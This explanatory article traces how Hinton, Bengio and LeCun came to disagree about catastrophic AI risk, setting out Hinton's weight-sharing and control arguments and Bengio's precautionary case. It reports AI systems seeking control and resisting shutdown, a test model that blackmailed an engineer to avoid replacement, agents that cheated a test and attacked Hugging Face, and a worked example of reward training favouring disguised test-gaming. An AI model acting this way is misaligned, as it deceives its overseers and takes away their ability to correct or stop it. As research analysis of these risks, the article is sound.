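# The split among deep learning's founders over catastrophic AI risk

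## The three researchers, their shared past and the terms of the dispute

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains artificial neural networks on data, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots, use it. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. LeCun rejects the warnings. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, described him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

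The three researchers defended the same unpopular method for decades, worked in one another's laboratories and wrote papers together. Their disagreement is therefore hard to attribute to rival schools of thought, and none of them can easily dismiss the others as not understanding the technology.

### What deep learning is and what each man added

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers x by a "weight" w, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" means there are many layers. To train the network, engineers run an example through it and measure the error E, the gap between the actual and desired outputs. Then they shift every weight slightly in the direction that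 lowers the error, replacing w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the network does the task well.

The designers choose the network's structure, its data and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Its behavior comes from a mass of numbers set during training, which people cannot interpret just by reading them. Much of the later dispute is about how much this matters.

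Training a neural network requires ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and this is hard to work out for weights in the early layers. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backward from the error at the output, layer by layer, so that one pass gives the correction for every weight. In a 1986 paper, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way form useful internal representations of their data, though others had derived the method earlier. Engadget's *Turing Award winners include AI giants from Facebook and Google* (2019) credited Hinton with proving that a then-rare algorithm could solve problems previously out of reach. He and Terrence Sejnowski also devised the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the statistical patterns in a set of examples.

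LeCun is best known for the convolutional neural network, a design suited to images. The network slides the same small filter across the whole picture instead of learning separate weights for each part, so it needs far fewer weights, and an edge detector that works in one corner works everywhere. LeCun developed the design at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, to read handwritten digits, and banks later used it to read checks.

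Bengio worked on language, where the number of possible word sequences is a problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten words, and no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. His solution was the word embedding, which the World Economic Forum (2026) counts as a landmark. The network learns a list of numbers for each word, and words used in similar ways get similar lists, so what it learns about a sentence with "cat" carries over to sentences with "dog". Bengio and his colleagues trained their network to predict the next word, which is also the basic training task of today's language models.

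In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, combined these lines of work. They used backpropagation to train a deep convolutional network and entered it in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognizing objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Large technology companies began hiring neural network researchers soon afterward. Hinton went to Google and LeCun to Facebook, while Bengio stayed at the Université de Montréal.

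### Careers, ties and honors

Neural networks were unfashionable for most of the three researchers' careers. *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the field was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on the perceptron, an early neural network. LeCun finished his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto, and joined Bell Labs in 1988. Bengio, who took his doctorate at McGill University in Montreal in 1991, worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. With two colleagues, they wrote a 1998 paper on document recognition that became a standard reference for convolutional networks.

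Interest in neural networks fell again around the turn of the century, when most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is partly government-funded, began to fund a small research network directed by Hinton. LeCun and Bengio were members and later ran it together. The funding was modest, but it kept a scattered group meeting and sharing results. In 2015 the three published a joint review of deep learning in *Nature*.

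The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, LeCun and Bengio the Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical component of computing (ACM, 2019). By then Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University, and Bengio led Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Hinton and LeCun gave the Turing Lecture together in 2019, and all three co-authored the written version, published two years later.

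The three later received Spain's Princess of Asturias Award in 2022 (with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind), the VinFuture Prize in 2024 and the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025, each time with other winners. Only Hinton has a Nobel Prize, the 2024 physics prize, which he shared with John Hopfield. CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), called Bengio the most cited scientist alive. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) is about the report's 2026 edition.

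All this explains why journalists and governments listen to them. It is weaker evidence about who is right, because the juries rewarded them for inventing methods and didn't test their skill at forecasting what those methods would lead to. Their jobs have also changed. Hinton left Google in 2023. In 2025, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero and LeCun left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs.

### What they signed together

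Discussion of AI risk predates the split. AI scientists and safety researchers published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, dates the letter to January 2015. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are listed consecutively among the prominent signatories to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The list also includes people who already expected AI to be dangerous, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

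The letter was easy to sign, both for researchers who thought extinction was likely and for those who mainly wanted more reliable software. The signatories wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and recommended more research on ensuring this. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" without saying what they were, and named no dangerous system, limit or deadline.

A second letter, announced in July 2015 at a major AI conference, was sharper. In Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories asked for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. All three researchers appear in the list of signatories reprinted by Ecohustler in *Slaughterbots AI powered killer robots could be impossible to turn off*. An early count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) listed 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI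 or robotics researchers. Only governments could enact the ban, and the signatories did not promise to refuse military work themselves. They worried about what armies and terrorists would do with obedient machines and did not address the risk that machines might stop obeying. Hinton and Bengio later helped write a similar appeal to Canada's prime minister, which the University of Ottawa published.

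The third text came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, the California site where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of gene splicing. According to Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers wanted to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", and reduced a long list of opinions to a set of principles. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23, which go much further than the letters by mentioning catastrophic and existential risk, AI that improves itself, and superintelligence. The evidence that the three laureates jointly supported the principles is weaker than for the two letters of 2015, which remain the firm cases of joint signing. Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) records that Bengio discussed the principles in an interview, but that doesn't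 show that he signed them.

The wording of the principles allowed people who disagreed about catastrophic risk to endorse them. The 21st principle says that planning and mitigation for such risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact", which is roughly the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who thinks the probability is practically zero can endorse that principle and conclude that almost nothing needs doing, while someone who puts it at one in ten would have to demand a vast effort. The organizers hoped only for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals".

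In 2023 Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and take actions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, for example by searching the web, writing a program and running it. Superintelligence, which does not exist yet, means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

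Catastrophic risk, as used here, is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. These outcomes differ, so a probability estimated for one does not apply to the others. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Those who fear it often argue from instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. A system with a harmless task will do worse at it if someone switches it off, so a capable enough system might resist being switched off without any malice or built-in wish to survive. One of the main disagreements is whether real systems would behave this way.

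People also apply "loss of control" to events much smaller than becoming permanently unable to stop an AI. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an open letter to researchers at AI companies, Bengio (2026) called the recent loss of control over AI agents "concerning". LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what their makers asked and that the enclosures meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Both descriptions can be true of one event, because engineers can briefly lose control of an agent if they build a bad enclosure.

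Two terms come up mostly on LeCun's side of the argument. Objective-driven AI, his proposed alternative to language models, would plan using a learned model of the world, under built-in objectives and limits. He has also long defended open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and change it.

The remaining terms concern politics. Restraint is a deliberate decision to delay or limit research, training or release, or to withhold research from publication. A gatekeeper is a body, such as a journal, funder or legislature, that can turn scientific advice into a binding rule. Perceived consensus is how much the public believes experts agree, regardless of how much they actually do.

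### Likelihood, timing and policy

People who argue publicly about AI risk tend to conflate how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen and what anyone should do about it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Hinton's most quoted number, for example, is 10%. In September 2026 the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, and he replied that 10% was not unreasonable, according to 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), an article for a Chinese financial news site. The article's headline summary changed this to more than 10%. Even the accurate version mixes likelihood with timing, since someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years could give a tiny figure for the next ten and still think the eventual danger enormous.

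LeCun's arguments also include separate claims about timing and likelihood. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction"), he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system. This claim about timing leaves open what happens once the new systems exist. He also made a claim about likelihood, saying that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards. Bengio could agree that well-regulated AI would be safe and reply that nobody has the standards yet.

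Policy depends on values and politics as well as forecasts. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely may still favor delay. Bengio goes further and writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", which makes the exact probability much less important. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can also disagree about policy if one of them believes that slowing down would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Hinton has described the choice as either joining a company that worries more about safety, in the hope that it reaches advanced AI first, or trying to slow everyone down. He prefers the second, and told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he was not convinced by the argument that Western companies must press on because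 China might otherwise win.

As of late 2026, Hinton thinks there is "a significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity, believes superintelligence is closer than he had expected, and wants development slowed while people work out how to live with it. Bengio wants the leading companies to slow down and urges their employees who put safety first to leave. At LawZero, he is trying to build AI that is safe by design. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, regards the recent incidents as preventable failures of engineering and oversight, and opposes a slowdown.

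## Why Geoffrey Hinton came to fear the systems he helped create

Hinton had misgivings about AI long before he thought the matter urgent. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* reports that he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The phrase echoed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". Hinton also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, apart from babies and their mothers. Much of his later argument was in place by 2015, but he thought there was plenty of time because he did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

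He gave up that assumption in early 2023. Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and the New York Times published the news on May 1. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work because bad actors could misuse it. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In an interview published on May 2, he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and that he thought it was already very close, according to Fortune (2023). In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he compared the new systems to aliens whom nobody had recognized because they spoke such good English, and said he had not slept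 properly for months.

In a June 2024 interview for a University of Edinburgh history project, Hinton said that he resigned "because I was old" (he was 75) and used the opportunity to warn people. News reports had generally presented the resignation as an act of conscience. He concentrated on the threat to human existence because the other dangers were already getting attention, while many people dismissed this one as science fiction. The resignation is therefore poor evidence of how alarmed he was. The change in his technical opinion is better evidence, because he has explained it in detail and given much the same explanation ever since.

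### The weight-sharing argument

For most of his career, Hinton aimed to make AI work more like the brain. He had "always believed" this would make it smarter, he said in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. He changed his mind when he decided that many copies of one digital network can pool what they learn, an advantage brains can never have.

Suppose a developer makes N copies of a network, all with the same weights w, and gives each copy different data. Copy number i measures its error Eᵢ and works out the change that would reduce it, −η·∂Eᵢ/∂w. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average:

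w ← w − η·(1/N)·(∂E₁/∂w + ∂E₂/∂w + … + ∂E_N/∂w)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so this is the same step that a single network would take after processing all N sets of data. A copy that processes only chemistry texts ends up with the same weights as a copy that processes only law texts, and those weights reflect what was learned from both subjects. Developers already train large models this way, on thousands of chips at once.

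In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton asked students to imagine a thousand friends who each take one of the university's thousand courses. If the friends could share weights as they went, each would know all thousand courses by the end.

Copies of a digital model can share what they learn by exchanging their connection strengths, or weights, but people can't. A connection strength in one brain is useful only among that brain's particular neurons, and no other brain has a matching connection to copy it into. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the student has to adjust their own connections until they could produce something similar. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. If copies of a network with a trillion weights exchanged only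 one bit per weight, each exchange would carry a trillion bits, as much as ten billion sentences. This is the basis of Hinton's remark that copies of a digital model share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people.

Networks with different designs cannot average their weights, but they still have a better method of teaching than people do. One network can train on another's outputs, a process called distillation. For each next word, the teacher network supplies a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, or 32,000 probabilities in Hinton's example. Naming only the correct entry would convey about 15 bits. The full list also shows which wrong answers are nearly right, which Hinton illustrates by noting that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

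The figure of "billions" compares the capacity of the two channels, which overstates the difference in what gets learned. Copies that read similar text will propose similar changes, so much of what they exchange is repetition. A short sentence can also teach a lot to a listener who already knows the background. The amount of text read is a fairer comparison. Someone who read 120,000 words a day for eighty years would read about 3.5 billion words. A training set of ten trillion words is nearly 3,000 times larger, which is consistent with the more modest claim in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person".

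His second piece of evidence that digital learning is superior comes from a *60 Minutes* interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship. He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He inferred that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The comparison shows that digital networks can hold a lot of facts. It is less convincing about intelligence in general, because the networks needed thousands of lifetimes of reading, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Brains may be good at a different problem, learning a lot from little experience. Still, Hinton's argument depends only on the networks' ability to hold so many facts, as long as developers can keep supplying data and electricity.

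### Mortal computation

Hinton came to this view while trying to build analog computers rather than digital ones. An article excerpted by TeamGerd describes analog computing as his last project at Google. A digital chip uses a lot of power to keep every signal a clean 0 or 1. Analog hardware instead does arithmetic through the physical behavior of the circuit. If a voltage stands for an input x and the conductance of a component stands for a weight w, the current through the component is their product. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so the circuit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … using very little power. A digital chip needs about 16 × 16 = 256 single-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers the simple way.

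Analog hardware is hard to train because backpropagation needs an exact description of what every unit did, and no two analog components behave exactly alike. In December 2022 Hinton published the forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't need such a description. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network processes real data in one pass and fake data in the other, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for the real examples and low for the fake ones. Each layer can do this without a model of the hardware above or below it.

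But weights learned in this way suit only the device that learned them. Hinton called this mortal computation. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as writing that such a computation "dies with the hardware", whereas the knowledge in a digital network is immortal because the same weights run on any suitable machine. An old analog computer could train a new one only by having the new one imitate its outputs, which Hinton described as "a slow and painful process".

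Hinton had set out to save energy, but he came to see the drawbacks of using analog hardware to do it. The abstract of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture, printed in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), describes the attractions of analog hardware but concludes that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge". He added that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog machines. In a later talk, summarized in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that digital is better "if energy is cheap".

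*Mortal Computation: A Foundation for Biomimetic Intelligence*, a 2023 paper, argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation, in which case it would have to work as the brain does. The success of digital models since then counts against that suggestion but doesn't refute it. Hinton, by contrast, valued analog machines for their safety, since he thought they would be less dangerous if they could not merge what they had learned.

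### From greater intelligence to loss of control

Weight sharing explains how a machine could come to know more than people do, but gives no reason to think that it would want anything. Hinton's Cambridge abstract goes no further than predicting that digital computation may soon be "much more intelligent than us". The abstract for his MIT talk later that year repeats the argument almost word for word, then adds that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it.

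Hinton's argument relies on instrumental goals, the smaller goals an agent sets on the way to a larger one, as a traveler plans first to get to the airport. An AI agent needs the ability to set such goals, and Hinton told his Edinburgh interviewers that a system with this ability would soon adopt the goal of getting more control, "because that makes it easier to do everything else". A robot would also need some built-in sense of self-preservation to avoid damaging itself, and he thought this could gradually lead it to develop desires of its own.

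*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example Hinton gave in September 2026, of an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. This is a significant concession, because it means one popular fear, of a machine that takes its orders too literally, shrinks as machines improve. But Hinton distinguishes understanding what people want from caring about it. He said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control to get things done.

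The argument therefore depends on claims that calculations about bits cannot support. The system must pursue goals over long periods instead of just answering questions. Its tendency to seek control must outweigh any tendency to follow human instructions that it learned in training. People must also fail to notice what it is doing or fail to stop it.

Hinton has said the most about the last of these. At Queen's, he argued that a person with a hand on the off switch is no protection, because a superintelligence could talk that person out of using it. He pointed to the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as proof that someone can cause a building to be invaded without going there. As evidence about motive, he cites experiments in which a model in a simulated company discovered that its operators might replace it and threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. The experiments show that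 a model can resort to blackmail without being told to. However, the setting was artificial, and the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use or whether better training would remove the tendency. Hinton also cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

In 2024 Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewers that keeping superintelligent beings under control was "improbable, but maybe possible".

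### The 10 to 20 percent estimate

Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. He did not calculate this figure. In 2024 he said his own impression was above 50%, and that he gave the lower figure to allow for colleagues who think the danger is smaller. He has complained that LeCun gives hardly any weight to the opinions of equally qualified experts. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Hinton"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the BBC in September 2026 that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though he considered 1% silly.

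Hinton's estimates of the risk have stayed at roughly 10 to 20%, but they cover different outcomes and periods. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20%, having earlier said 10%. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records an estimate of 20% for catastrophic harm within twenty years. Fortune gives 10 to 20% as the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists, which assumes that somebody builds it. The 10% he accepted in September 2026 covers only the next ten years.

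If we assume that the risk is the same every year, the 2024 estimate comes to between 3.5 and 7% per decade, and the 2025 estimate to between 10 and 11%, although for a broader class of disasters. The 2026 figure is 10% per decade for the worst disaster of all. So he has become more pessimistic, mainly because he expects the danger to arrive sooner. He told the BBC that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

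Jensen Huang, a founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, saying that it was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, since his company sells most of the hardware on which AI runs, but he is right that the 10% figure doesn't come from a record of past cases or a tested model. Hinton has also made at least one famous forecasting error: in 2016 he predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. He has since admitted, in an interview summarized by CEOInterviews, that he didn't fully understand what radiologists do. But Huang exaggerated in saying that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong, since Hinton spent decades correctly insisting that neural networks would work.

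Hinton answered in the Guardian on October 13, the day he and Bengio signed an open letter about containing AI models that can hack. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that with an AI takeover "you don't get a second chance".

The bus comparison is a good answer to people who think a danger must be probable before it deserves attention. It is a weaker answer to Huang, who was asking why anybody should believe the 10%. A bus company could estimate its risk by counting past crashes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe. Staying off the bus is also easy, whereas giving up AI would mean giving up medical advances that Hinton expects. Hinton can still make the more modest claim that nobody has shown the risk to be negligible. That is enough to justify a demand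 for safety testing, which is mostly what his policy proposals ask for.

### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Hinton proposed that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, so that people could survive alongside machines they can't control. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025). He argues that a baby is the only known case of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one, an exception he had mentioned in 2015. He says the baby can do this because evolution made its crying unbearable to its mother.

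A superintelligent system could presumably rewrite its own code, so Hinton has to explain why it would not delete its maternal instinct. He answers that most human mothers would never choose to switch off their concern for their children, even if doing so made life easier (Zhao, 2025). At Queen's he added that caring AIs would have to police the uncaring ones, because people could not.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, told CNN that Hinton's proposal framed the problem the wrong way and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Hinton accepts that his proposal gives up human control. He told Zhao that "we are the babies", and he expected technology executives to dislike the idea for that reason. LeCun disputed the proposal's novelty more than its substance. He wrote that Hinton was offering a simplified version of LeCun's own long-standing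 plan to build fixed objectives and guardrails into AI.

A further problem is that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about people in a way that would hold up in situations unlike its training. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years by favoring mothers whose offspring survived, yet some mothers still neglect or kill their children. Hinton's point about self-modification can also count against his argument, because a system that wants to keep its values will keep flawed ones just as firmly. An AI that cared about something slightly different from human welfare would resist correction, so its developers would have to get its values right the first time.

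Hinton has said that the proposal "is not very good" and presents it as a direction for research. In the interview summarized by CEOInterviews, he said he was slightly more optimistic than he had been a year or two earlier that someone could design AI that cares about people.

### His statements in the autumn of 2026

Hinton spent much of the autumn on policy. On September 16 he addressed a closed briefing for US senators, then told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test advanced models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that a drug is safe. *Hinton最新访谈* ("Hinton's latest interview," 2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes an October 6 podcast interview in which he said that society had one or two years to prepare and that AI development will not stop.

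Hinton wants everyone to slow down, but in September he compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes and said its purpose was not to stop people from developing things. Requiring approval before release would partly serve both aims, since it would ban nothing but make every company wait until it has evidence. He has never expected a complete halt. In 2023 he told The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" to wish AI would go away, but that AI was too useful for that to happen.

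His interviews became more pessimistic in November. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, quotes him as conceding that humanity might turn out to have been better off without AI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual event on AI safety, he said that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field, who covered the lectures for Forbes Australia, also reports that he summed up the problem by saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Later that month he told Kennedy that AI systems able to develop their own successors were close, and that people were putting far too little effort into learning to share the planet with a superintelligence.

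In the interview with Booth, he also warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’* reports his view that governments may not regulate AI properly until such an incident happens.

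## Why Yoshua Bengio turned from building AI to limiting its risks

Bengio changed his mind in the same few months as Hinton. He had come across the argument for existential risk years earlier, when he reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI. In his 2023 blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he followed Russell's reasoning but still believed that AI research was good for society. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

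When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more struck by how well it handled language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought deep learning most lacked. He had spent more than two years on his own method for adding that ability, but he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that all three laureates had revised their estimates, so LeCun apparently shared some of the surprise without drawing the same conclusion about the risks.

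Bengio's first public step was fairly cautious. He signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and explained why in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (April 2023). He wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. He worried mainly that people might use convincing machines to manipulate voters or concentrate power. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future. A month later he was writing mainly about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

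### What he means by motivated reasoning

In his October 2026 essay for Transformer, Bengio writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He was "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time.

His 2023 account was gentler. He objected to a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said, and he described a mistaken forecast and a tendency to look the other way. But he already suspected that self-image had played a part. Most people want to think of themselves as good, and a scientist whose identity is built on useful work has a strong reason to find reassuring arguments convincing.

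The reassuring arguments also let researchers who believed them sincerely agree that safety mattered without changing their own work. If human-level AI was centuries away, there was no hurry, and if it would look nothing like current systems, nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

Bengio's bias may explain why he ignored the warnings, but it doesn't show that they were right. He could have held a correct view for bad reasons. His current views may also be biased, since he runs an organization whose purpose depends on the danger being real. In 2023 he conceded that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he spoke openly about his feelings for his grandson, then 20 months old.

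### The argument for precaution

Bengio has never relied on a single number in the way that Hinton's listeners rely on his 10%. His argument, which he developed over several posts, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work may come soon.
2. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will have the goals its developers intend.
3. A system that is more capable than people and has the wrong goals could do harm that nobody can reverse.
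4. Society should therefore take precautions now, without waiting for a precise probability of disaster.

Bengio defended the first premise in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), starting from the view that brains are biological machines, so other machines could in principle do what brains do. He argued, as Hinton does, that a computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people because its copies could pool what they learn. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), written after a year of debates, many of them with LeCun, he added that AI would need to match the best people only at AI research, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, all working without rest on a successor.

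In 2024 Bengio thought the missing piece was a way to combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. By 2026 he was describing training in reasoning and tool use as ordinary stages of building a model, so the premise looks stronger than when he wrote it. "Soon" could also mean decades, since he allows for either a few years or decades in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, and he argues that laws and treaties can take decades too.

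The second premise comes from the difficulty of writing complete instructions. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a set of safety rules, written in ordinary language, that say what it must not do. There is no problem if the AI can easily reach the goal under any reasonable reading of the rules. Otherwise, it will search for plans that reach the goal and satisfy the rules' wording, and the better it is at searching, the more likely it is to find one that defeats their purpose. Bengio compares this to a team of lawyers trying to maximize profit within the letter of the law. In his 2023 example, which resembles Hinton's about carbon dioxide, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions were unclear about harm.

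Because of the third premise, Bengio won't rely on trial and error, the usual way engineers make technology safe. He adds that someone might deliberately give an AI murderous goals. He considers this the simplest route to disaster, since explaining it requires no theory of how a machine comes to have bad goals of its own.

The 2023 post proves less than its formal layout of hypotheses and claims suggests. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that "could" behave catastrophically, and he admits that one of his three claims follows more or less from the definitions. He makes a good case that people could build such a system once they know how to build superintelligence, but that is little help in estimating how likely a disaster is. He relies on precaution to fill that gap, citing a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the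 chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Szilard's approach makes sense for deciding how to act, even if Fermi's is a reasonable way to decide what to believe.

### How reward training can teach a system to cheat

Bengio's second premise became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack began when agents cheated on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* tried to explain such behavior without assuming that the systems are conscious. He says an AI "seeks" something only in the way a plant seeks sunlight.

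Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. The people who wrote that text were pursuing their own goals, including survival and control, so the model picks up behavior that serves those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different behaviors and they adjust its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. They reward correct answers, completed tasks, and replies that human raters approve of. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a flattering answer may score better than a true one, and an undetected fake result scores as well as a real one.

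This can favor hidden cheating. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent must repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and earns 1 point if the checker accepts the result and 0 otherwise. An honest repair works 30% of the time. The checker catches the agent 90% of the time if it deletes the tests, but only 20% of the time if it writes code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. The average rewards are 0.3 for honest work, 0.1 for deleting the tests and 0.8 for the disguised cheating. If the agent happens to try the disguised method, training will make it more common, although nobody set out to reward deception.

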